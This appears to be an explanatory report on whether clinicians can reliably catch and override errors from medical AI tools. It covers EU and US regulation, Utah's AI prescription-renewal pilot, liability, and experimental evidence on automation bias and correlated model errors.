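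- **Prescription renewals.** Doctors reviewing an AI system in Utah disagreed with 9% of its recommendations to renew.

Ranking these tools by their rates would be a mistake, because deleting one wrong word can matter more than discarding a whole reply, and a sepsis alert that is right 38% of the time may be well worth having.

### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal description of override, but it doesn't yet apply to clinical tools. It divides the work between the provider, usually the developer, and the deployer, such as a hospital. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what the provider of a high-risk system must enable the people overseeing it to do:

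- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 sets out the hospital's duties. It requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority", along with support (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). Authority is easy to overlook. For example, a trainee who has to justify every rejection to a consultant has little authority to reject the tool's output, even if the software provides a button for it.

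Together the two articles cover most of what clinicians need to override a tool, but not how well they do it. Article 14 sets no minimum rate for detecting the tool's errors, and a provider might meet the requirement on automation bias with little more than training and a warning. For certain systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, it requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for a cancer diagnosis.

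The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage
- 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it falls under product safety law, as many medical devices do

The August 2026 deadline that Dennstädt and colleagues give is therefore out of date. Hospitals probably needed the extra time, since only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU-commissioned study felt ready for the Act.

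Many products will be exempt for longer. If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules won't apply to any unit of that model, including those sold later, until its design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore buy an image reader in 2029 that never had to meet Article 14, and the exemption would cover the hospital's duties as well as the manufacturer's. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, and this deadline may apply to some public hospitals.

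The Commission can also limit Article 14 for medical devices where device law already gives equal protection. It has until August 2027 to specify those cases. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 but not Article 26, so hospitals would still have to appoint competent overseers. A separate proposal from December 2025 would go further and make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*.

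Providers and deployers already have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The July regulation weakened this duty, so organisations no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level. Ambient scribes may fall outside the high-risk rules if their makers sell them purely as documentation software.

### The US exemption

In the US, a clinician's ability to override software can keep it out of device regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify for the exclusion, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, support a healthcare professional's decisions, and let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on them.

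The last condition concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do. The exemption doesn't depend on how often clinicians actually review the basis for a recommendation, or whether they catch errors when they do, so a product can avoid FDA review because of a safeguard that nobody has measured.

The FDA issued its latest interpretation, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in January. Under one change, it intends not to enforce device rules on a tool that gives a single recommendation instead of a list, provided only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't define that phrase. The change seems sensible where guidelines allow only one treatment. But a single recommendation doesn't prompt a doctor to compare options, as a list does.

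The FDA now also says that software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). That makes sense, because a doctor with 90 seconds can't check much. But the agency hasn't said how urgent a decision must be to count as "time-critical," and The National Law Review notes that the term could cover many healthcare settings. The FDA will also consider how automated the software is.

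According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the developer built and validated the algorithm. These details are meant to show that a clinician can review the basis for the software's recommendations. They would help a doctor decide whether to trust a tool in general, but they help less with a particular answer from an LLM, where she needs to know why the model recommended this drug for this patient. Covington notes that the guidance does not specifically address AI.

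### State laws that require review

A few US states require a professional to review AI output. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review all the records it creates. An Illinois law from August 2025 bars therapists from using AI to make therapeutic decisions, or to generate treatment plans that a licensed professional hasn't reviewed and approved. California is less strict. It requires a disclaimer on AI-written clinical messages unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them.

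Other state laws deal with insurers. In California, since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified professional can deny care as medically unnecessary, whatever the insurer's software recommends. These laws protect patients from wrongly refused care, but not from clinical errors such as a misread scan. The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of US doctors, includes insurers' use of AI among the three areas in its brief *AI state advocacy policy priorities*.

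None of these laws ensures a good review. A Texas doctor who skims an AI-drafted note in ten seconds has arguably reviewed it, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise.

### Eye screening without a reviewer

Some tools give a result without a clinician checking each case. The best established is the system for diabetic eye disease tested on 900 people, which the FDA authorised in 2018. A trained operator in an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in a year.

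Three safeguards replace clinician override. The tool is meant only to find more than mild disease in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the disease. It gives no result if the photographs are too poor. The developer had to meet preset accuracy targets before selling the tool. In the trial, its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 91%.

Specialists see the patients the software refers, so they can correct false positives. Suppose the software screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. It refers 87 of them, along with about 81 healthy people. It sends the other 13 people with the disease home for a year, and no clinician looks at their photographs, so nobody can override those results. This may still be better than no screening, since many people with diabetes never get their eyes checked, but the safety of those 13 depends on the tool's accuracy and on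 their coming back next year.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has gone further by letting an AI system authorise treatment. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions there under a state programme that waives certain laws for companies testing new technology. Patients choose from about 190 medicines, answer questions and pay $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

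The pilot starts with full clinician override and gradually removes it. Doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before they go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone and calls in a clinician only when its own rules require it, with what Healthesystems describes as monthly reviews. However, Healthesystems describes the first stage as covering 250 patients in total, which would be a much weaker test than 250 requests per group.

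The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* never allows the system to start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled drugs. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the system checks for warning signs and drug interactions, and that patients it doesn't clear can have a free video visit with a doctor.

Reviewing 250 cases can find common problems but often misses rare ones. If doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or about one in 80. If they found none in all 1,250 reviews, it could still be as high as about one in 400. A group of medicines could also pass review mainly because of the results for one popular drug, even if reviewers saw only a few requests for a riskier one.

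In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The doctors therefore objected to renewals in about 6.5% of all requests, which would have gone to the pharmacy without their review.

Not all of them would have been mistakes. Slides from the State of Utah report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, that the system generally erred towards caution, and that most disagreements involved mild risks. Agreement between doctors is a fair benchmark, but similar agreement rates can hide different kinds of error, because two doctors may disagree about a borderline case while the AI misses something both would have noticed.

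Later figures are harder to interpret. Between January and September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, and state reviewers flagged 13 renewals where both doctors disagreed with it, Nonalgorithmic reports. The company says that 97% of its results agree with human doctors and that there have been no adverse events. If only completed renewals count towards the 250, at most two groups of medicines could have got past the first stage by the end of September. In July, doctors were still reviewing every order, and the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

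The system's ability to escalate cases is the most important replacement for override, and it depends on the data the system can access. Some of the medicines, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, require regular blood tests. Nonalgorithmic cites an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that found no public evidence that the system sees patients' laboratory results or doctors' notes. The article states, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A doctor who can't find a recent blood test can order one. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make access to the patient's existing record a condition of the pilot, and the state's slides list better record access among its changes.

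Perrone reports that the board overseeing the pilot had five AI specialists and no doctors, and that members of the state's medical licensing board learned of the launch from the news. In March, eleven of those members asked the state to halt the pilot. Utah has since recruited clinicians to review the results. The federal exemption for reviewable advice covers software for professionals, not patients, but the FDA has taken a hands-off approach to the pilot, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

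### Who answers for an error

In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, published a policy that calls the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any harm. Ashoo points out that the same policy accepts that doctors may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation. They still have to justify their decision. The policy isn't law, but state boards can discipline doctors, and courts decide malpractice claims separately.

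The AMA's latest issue brief proposes distinct responsibilities for doctors, developers and healthcare organisations, as Vaidya (2026) reported in November in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. In the AMA's view, doctors shouldn't have to prevent AI from harming patients when much of a tool's development and deployment is outside their control. This is the position of a doctors' organisation with an obvious interest in the matter, and it doesn't bind any court, although the article's headline makes it sound like a change in the law.

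The AMA's argument is still good because different people can prevent different errors. In the invented discharge summary, either the doctor or the developer could have prevented the "MS" mistake, but only the hospital or developer could have discovered that the tool left out mobility problems more often for women. Blaming the doctor for the second failure wouldn't make it less likely to happen again.

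Liability can also discourage override. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 73% thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed it. A doctor who knows this has a reason to go along with a flag she thinks is wrong. She could also be sued for following bad advice, which is why Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* says doctors are in a "no-win" position.

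The case for holding the company responsible is stronger when no clinician reviews the output. The AMA has said since 2019 that developers of autonomous tools must accept liability for their failures, and the maker of the eye-screening system has agreed to do so. In the EU, a new product liability directive takes effect on 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Patients harmed by a defective AI tool sold after that date can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence.

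Responsibility is much less clear in Utah. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper traces it through the developer, a contracted doctor who reviewed an earlier batch, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. The company carries malpractice insurance, and the state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies. But according to the paper, the terms of service deny any doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. The state's slides mention updates to clarify liability. The agreement also relieves the company of the usual duty to keep each patient's medical record and provide it on request, so a patient harmed by a renewal might struggle to show what information the system had when it approved the drug.

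## How often do clinicians notice that the AI is wrong?

Clinicians miss many AI errors, and in several experiments they missed most. In AI-written text, they caught from 16% to 82% of errors, depending on the kind of error and the setting. They also rejected a lot of correct advice, though fewer studies measure how often this happens.

Only some experiments measure how often clinicians notice the AI's errors. Others compare clinicians' accuracy when the AI is right with their accuracy when it is wrong. This is a less direct measure of detection, because a doctor can notice that advice looks odd and follow it anyway, or miss the error and still reach the right answer.

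### Errors in drafts and other text

The lowest detection rate comes from a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, which Ashoo summarises. Junior clinicians reviewed medical information from GPT-4o in simulated encounters and detected 15.8% of the hallucinations. 13% of the clinicians detected none, but they may have been as careful as the rest. If every clinician saw 12 hallucinations and had a 15.8% chance of spotting each one, about 13% would miss them all by chance (0.842^12 ≈ 0.13).

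Ashoo's summary doesn't give the number of clinicians or mention whether they knew the material contained errors. People told to look for errors would probably find more than people who are simply using the text. Ashoo also cautions that the result may not apply to experienced doctors.

Experienced doctors did only slightly better with drafted replies to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area saw 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit each reply before sending it. On average they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four.

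For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors missed the error. According to epocrates, doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, or seven to nine doctors per draft. So another four to eight doctors per draft made edits but left the error in. Medical Economics reports that some of the errors had serious safety implications, yet 90% of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy.

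The most realistic test is the trial in a children's emergency department (an October 2026 preprint, summarised by Yesil), because it used real patients and errors that the model happened to make. Researchers randomised 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

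Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations (27%). With so few errors, the true rates could be from 60% to 95% for additions and from 11% to 50% for abbreviations. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

Twenty of the 44 errors therefore remained after review, although clinicians had edited most of the drafts. The trial's assessors rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as seriously consequential, and families understood the documents about equally well in both groups. These results are reassuring, but 58 AI-drafted documents from a single centre can't rule out a serious error in one of every 20 documents.

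### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its mistakes. The evidence is a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, with a preprint titled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside ordinary resources.

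Half the doctors got unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial's registration, reproduced by MedPath, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and identifiable by trained doctors. About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three doctors scored the reasoning without knowing which group it came from. The group with planted errors averaged 73.3% and the other group 84.9%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 76.1% and 90.5%, a difference of 18 points after adjustment.

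These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on the error-free cases, the gap on the other three was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis.

However, the comparison group had good AI advice, and no group worked without AI. Some of the gap may therefore reflect help the doctors didn't get rather than harm from being misled. The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't support Ashoo's claim that AI training made no difference to automation bias, since untrained doctors might have done even worse.

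A study of skin disease gives a better idea of how doctors respond to a model's natural errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an answer, with citations, from CORA, a retrieval system that used the open-weight model Llama 4 Scout. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

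The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these (64.6%) and gave it up in 17.

This is a fairly good result, but the study conditions favoured it. The doctors had committed to an answer before seeing CORA's and were required to inspect the sources, two steps that a doctor between appointments may skip.

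### Images and risk estimates

Sánchez reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to the standard BI-RADS categories. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had invented them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
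|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of the 12 mammograms may have been harder than the rest, so the suggestions may not explain the whole drop. Still, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the 12 wrong.

Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), with and without AI markings. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers dropped from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group probably had only three readers, so one expert who was unusually resistant to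 the AI's markings could have accounted for much of the difference.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback on X-rays reduced accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. AI feedback still helped both groups overall, even though the model was poor.

At first glance, pathologists seem harder to sway. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate. The study looked at whether they put each sample above or below a threshold of 25%. In 560 assessments with AI, they changed sides to agree with the AI only 67 times, correctly in 29 cases and mistakenly in 38.

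The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560 assessments). But the 560 include assessments where the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so the 7% isn't comparable to the two-thirds of faulty messages that doctors missed. The comparable figure would be how often experts followed the AI when it was wrong and disagreed with them, which must be higher.

Clinicians can read an image correctly and still follow the AI's wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists assessed breast images alongside wrong AI estimates of risk. They changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly. They chose the wrong category but the right management in 4.3% of evaluations. Researchers who scored only the category would have missed most of the AI's influence.

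Clinicians may miss an AI's errors even when they see patients' outcomes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some simulated patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective in them. Neither their attitude to AI nor their view of this system's reliability made a difference. One explanation is that a doctor who treats one group more also sees more recoveries after treatment in that group, which appears to confirm the AI's classification.

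The main counterexample is *How vulnerable are doctors to unsafe hallucinatory AI suggestions?*, an observational study of doctors using a decision-support tool in a physical intensive care simulation centre. It concluded that most unsafe recommendations would be stopped. A dangerous treatment may be easier to recognise than a slightly wrong diagnosis, and intensive care doctors have strong expectations about what comes next for a patient in front of them. Both factors would make their detection rate a poor guide to how closely a clinician reads a draft letter.

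### Correct advice that clinicians reject

A clinician who is too suspicious of AI can also harm patients. In the dermatology study, doctors were wrong at first and CORA was right in 171 decisions. They adopted its answer in 110 and refused it in 61. They lost more than three times as many correct answers by refusing good advice as by accepting bad advice (17).

Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), about five points better than the doctors using it. On average, the doctors would have answered more of these questions correctly if they had always deferred to CORA. But an exam question contains everything needed to answer it, whereas a doctor in a clinic often has information that the model lacks, such as what the rash looked like last week.

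*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar pattern in three randomised trials. In the first, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer, and didn't automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. The third, from 2026, found that AI help improved diagnosis, again without a clear advantage over the AI alone. The doctors may have rejected good answers or asked questions that didn't elicit them, but the summary results don't distinguish between the two.

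Editing can also make a draft worse. In a Korean emergency department study summarised by JUCM, six doctors wrote discharge notes for 50 cases manually and later edited LLM drafts for the same cases. The edited notes were better than the manual ones but less complete than the unedited drafts, with completeness scores of 4.23 and 4.34 out of 5 respectively. The difference is small, and the doctors may have had good reasons for some of the cuts, but they apparently also removed some material worth keeping.

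Ordinary prescribing software shows how far this can go, since almost none of the overrides of its kidney-function advice were appropriate.

### Good judgement or general suspicion?

A clinician who rejected all of the AI's advice would have a detection rate of 100%. To judge how well clinicians review AI, studies therefore need separate measures of how well they tell right advice from wrong and how willing they are to reject advice in general.

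Psychologists do this with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who accepts 84% of correct advice and 16% of wrong advice has a d′ of about 2. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad has a d′ of 0, whether they accept most advice (84% of both kinds) or reject most of it (accepting 16% of both).

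Chanda and colleagues report enough data to calculate this for decisions where CORA and a doctor disagreed and one of them was right. The last column shows the formula's output for their results.

| Decisions | Accepted CORA's advice when it was correct | Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.3% | 35.4% | 0.74 |
| Doctor thought a citation supported CORA | 76.9% | 65.2% | 0.34 |
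| Doctor thought no citation did | 34.0% | 8.0% | 0.99 |

A d′ of 0.74 means the doctors had some ability to tell when CORA was right, but not much. A citation that appeared to support its advice made them far more willing to accept it, whether the advice was right or wrong. They may also have been worse at telling right advice from wrong in those cases, but the two groups had only 23 and 25 wrong answers, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

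The researchers didn't randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations, so the link between citations and acceptance may run both ways. A doctor who was already inclined to accept CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously.

Most of the other experiments can't distinguish clinicians who recognise the AI's errors from clinicians who distrust its output in general. In the emergency department trial, a clinician who indiscriminately deleted a third of every draft would have removed many unsupported additions. Yesil's summary doesn't include the number of correct statements that clinicians also deleted, which is needed to tell the two apart.

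### What makes errors easier or harder to catch

Whether clinicians notice an error seems to depend most on what kind of error it is. They are likely to wonder where an unsupported addition came from. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it has an obvious source in the notes, and omissions are probably harder still.

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, offers some of the best evidence for human checking. It reports that human review of notes made by speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, presumably the share of notes affected. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in their sentence, which a moderately careful reader will notice. LLM mistakes usually make sense in context, so reviewers may miss more of them. Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, describes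 a trial which found that well-written but fabricated research abstracts could persuade acute care doctors to act on them.

The junior clinicians in the GPT-4o study didn't detect more hallucinations as the stakes rose. The trainee radiologists deferred to the AI more readily on what to do for the patient than on how to categorise the image, even though the decision about what to do for the patient is more consequential.

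In all three image studies that compared them, senior staff resisted wrong AI suggestions better than juniors did. Better judgement may be only part of the reason. The radiographers trusted AI less than the students did, and *The impact of AI feedback* suggests that this may have anchored them to their first decision. If so, they would also reject more correct advice.

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* notes that junior doctors gain the most from correct AI advice and lose the most from wrong advice. But experience wasn't enough on its own, since the study's emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle collapsed lungs with AI help. There is little evidence that seniority helps doctors catch errors in AI-written text. Biro's participants were practising doctors, and they missed most of them.

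**Time pressure.** Based on research into other kinds of automation, AHRQ expects automation bias to be worse when people are busy. In the tumour-cell study, experts made mistakes by following the AI about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but under pressure their estimates in those cases were further from the truth. Having more time doesn't eliminate the bias. Doctors in the *NEJM AI* trial still showed it with an average of 12 and a half minutes per case, which is longer than many real appointments.

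Explanations tend to make people agree with the AI, whether or not it is right. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors. It also cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the advice didn't eliminate the effect.

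Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy among 111 medical students, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over no explanation. The students were novices, so the result may not hold for people with more knowledge to check an explanation against. In the radiography study, heatmaps, which colour the part of an image that influenced the software, were more likely to leave users unsure of their diagnosis. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* suggests that cues about how far to trust a particular answer are more promising than explanations of it.

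In the dermatology study, doctors who started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when CORA was wrong and none of its sources seemed to support it. When a source did seem to support CORA's wrong answer, they dropped the right one in 15 of 23 cases. A lack of apparent support also put doctors off good advice. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they rejected 33 of the 50 answers that seemed unsupported. Ashoo notes that there is little research on whether doctors can spot a wrong conclusion when every citation behind it is accurate.

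A study of skin diagnosis published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 found that people, including physicians, deferred more to the AI if they saw its answer before forming their own, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The 2026 trial in *AI Consilium* tested the AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion, and diagnosis improved either way. So judging first probably reduces deference but isn't essential for the AI to be useful. Doctors can't judge first when the AI drafts a note, because the draft is meant to save them from writing one.

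### When errors become rarer

Clinicians probably catch a smaller share of errors as AI improves, though none of these experiments varied the AI's error rate to test this. In all of them, the AI made far more errors than a good product would. It was wrong in half the cases for doctors in the flawed-advice group of the *NEJM AI* trial, in 30% of the mammograms after the first ten, in 22% of the drafted messages and in about 12.5% of the dermatology decisions. In live use at the University of California, Davis, about one scribe draft in 19 had a potentially serious error.

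Automation complacency is one reason to expect clinicians to notice fewer AI errors over time, though the evidence for it comes from other kinds of automation, not clinical AI.

Clinicians could catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, even if they stayed fully alert. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2, much better than the dermatologists, and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting missed errors and wrongful overrides equally. If 30% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer does best by being fairly suspicious and catches 72% of the errors. If only 5% are wrong, most doubts turn out to be false alarms, so the same reviewer does best by rejecting only outputs that look very wrong, and catches 32% of the errors.

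In medicine, missing an AI error is often worse than overriding the AI when it is right, so a sensible clinician would stay more suspicious than this and the fall would be smaller.

Patients would still be safer with the more accurate tool. In 1,000 outputs, the less accurate tool makes 300 errors, of which reviewers miss about 85, while the more accurate one makes 50, of which they miss about 34. But reviewers contribute less of the protection when the software is more accurate, so the detection rates in these experiments are probably too high for a tool that is usually right.

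The findings are also uncertain because the hallucination study and the *NEJM AI* trial both used GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, and newer models make different mistakes. Repeating the experiments with natural errors from a current model would require reading many drafts. If one draft in 200 contained a serious error, researchers would need 20,000 drafts to collect 100 errors, and someone would have to find all 100 before counting how many the clinicians had missed.

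## Why rely on override if clinicians miss errors, and what makes it work better?

Override is worth keeping because clinicians can have information about a patient that the software lacks, and their mistakes tend to differ from the software's. But a clinician who corrects few errors and changes many correct outputs makes care worse, and this happens more easily as tools become more accurate. Hospitals can make override more likely to help by changing how clinicians review outputs, although most proposed changes have little direct evidence behind them.

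### The argument for a human backstop

The claim that override is essential rests on four premises:

1. Automated controls leave some errors in the output.
2. Software that checks other software can share its blind spots.
3. The clinician has independent knowledge of the patient.
4. The clinician can act before an error does harm.

Automated controls still leave errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that split each answer into claims, checked every claim and corrected the ones that failed. An audit found 284 hallucinations in the first drafts and 32 final answers that were still wrong (1.7%). The paper reports this as a roughly tenfold reduction, but that figure compares individual hallucinations with whole answers, and one wrong answer can contain several hallucinations. The entire project cost about $50,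 so more checking of this kind is affordable.

Answers drawn from patients' own records also contain errors. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an oncologist reviewed the 78 answers an automated grader had marked wrong and found clinically significant errors in 48, or about 3% of all 1,664 answers. The real rate may be higher, since this count leaves out any errors the grader missed.

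There is strong evidence that language models in general tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap was greater between accurate models and between models from the same developer, so more accurate models may be worse at catching each other's mistakes.

When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select it.

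Using a different kind of checker doesn't always help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specially for grading. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that such errors are hard to find because software can look for contradictions, but models that consistently make the same mistake don't contradict each other. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI scribes in use, gives a clinical example in which two products recorded a treatment as given after the same consultation, although the clinician had explicitly retracted it.

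By contrast, *Theoria* (2026) compared a checker that works step by step with two that judge a whole solution at once. At least one checker erred on 15 problems, but all three erred on only two of them. The paper concludes that combining methods could recover 87% of the errors. That is probably optimistic, because someone would still have to know which checker to believe, as with the 15 legal models.

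Doctors seem to be more useful than a second model for checking a model's output. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a comparison by Zöller and colleagues on 2,133 written cases, in which doctors' errors differed from models' errors more than the models' errors differed from one another. This is the best evidence for having a person do the checking, and it applies even if the person is no more accurate than the software.

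Clinicians and software can make different mistakes without those mistakes being independent, though. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe a study in which experienced endoscopists classified bowel polyps correctly 75.2% of the time and software did so 71.6% of the time. When the two agreed, they were right 78.1% of the time. If they had made independent mistakes on a yes-or-no question, that figure would have been about 88%, so the same polyps were presumably hard for both.

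### What the clinician knows, and when

*Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* argues that AI can't replace clinicians because they can interpret data, stay aware of the situation and draw on experience. This applies much better to a doctor who examined the patient that morning than to one who has read only the AI's summary. If the summary leaves out a lung nodule, a night-shift doctor who has never met the patient has no reason to look for one.

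Even the full record may not stay independent of AI for long. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers added synthetic AI content, including unsupported tentative diagnoses, to hospital records from before LLMs existed. Models that then summarised the records repeated some of these diagnoses, and standard quality measures didn't detect this. A clinician who checked 24 pairs of summaries found ten such cases, all worded as possibilities. The researchers chose those pairs to validate an automated evaluator, so the result isn't an error rate. But a doctor who checks such a summary against the chart will find the false diagnosis there too.

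A tool can also repeat the clinician's own diagnoses. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial by Everett and colleagues in which the model's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in 3% when it answered first. The analysis covered 58 cases. Clinicians who see their own list repeated as a second opinion may become more confident without good reason.

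Clinicians who review an AI's work from a distance know less about the patient and have less power to act. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients and drafts a message for a doctor to approve later. Actors played the patients, and the doctors accepted the message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. In interviews, the doctors said they had too little freedom to contact the patient or escalate care. Some might have decided differently if they could have asked the patient one more question.

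Override relies on the clinician being able to act before harm occurs. This holds for a draft that waits for a signature, but not when the tool fails to produce something it should have. Sánchez summarises an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model across 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. Clinicians could dismiss the false alerts, but in two-thirds of sepsis cases there was no alert to override.

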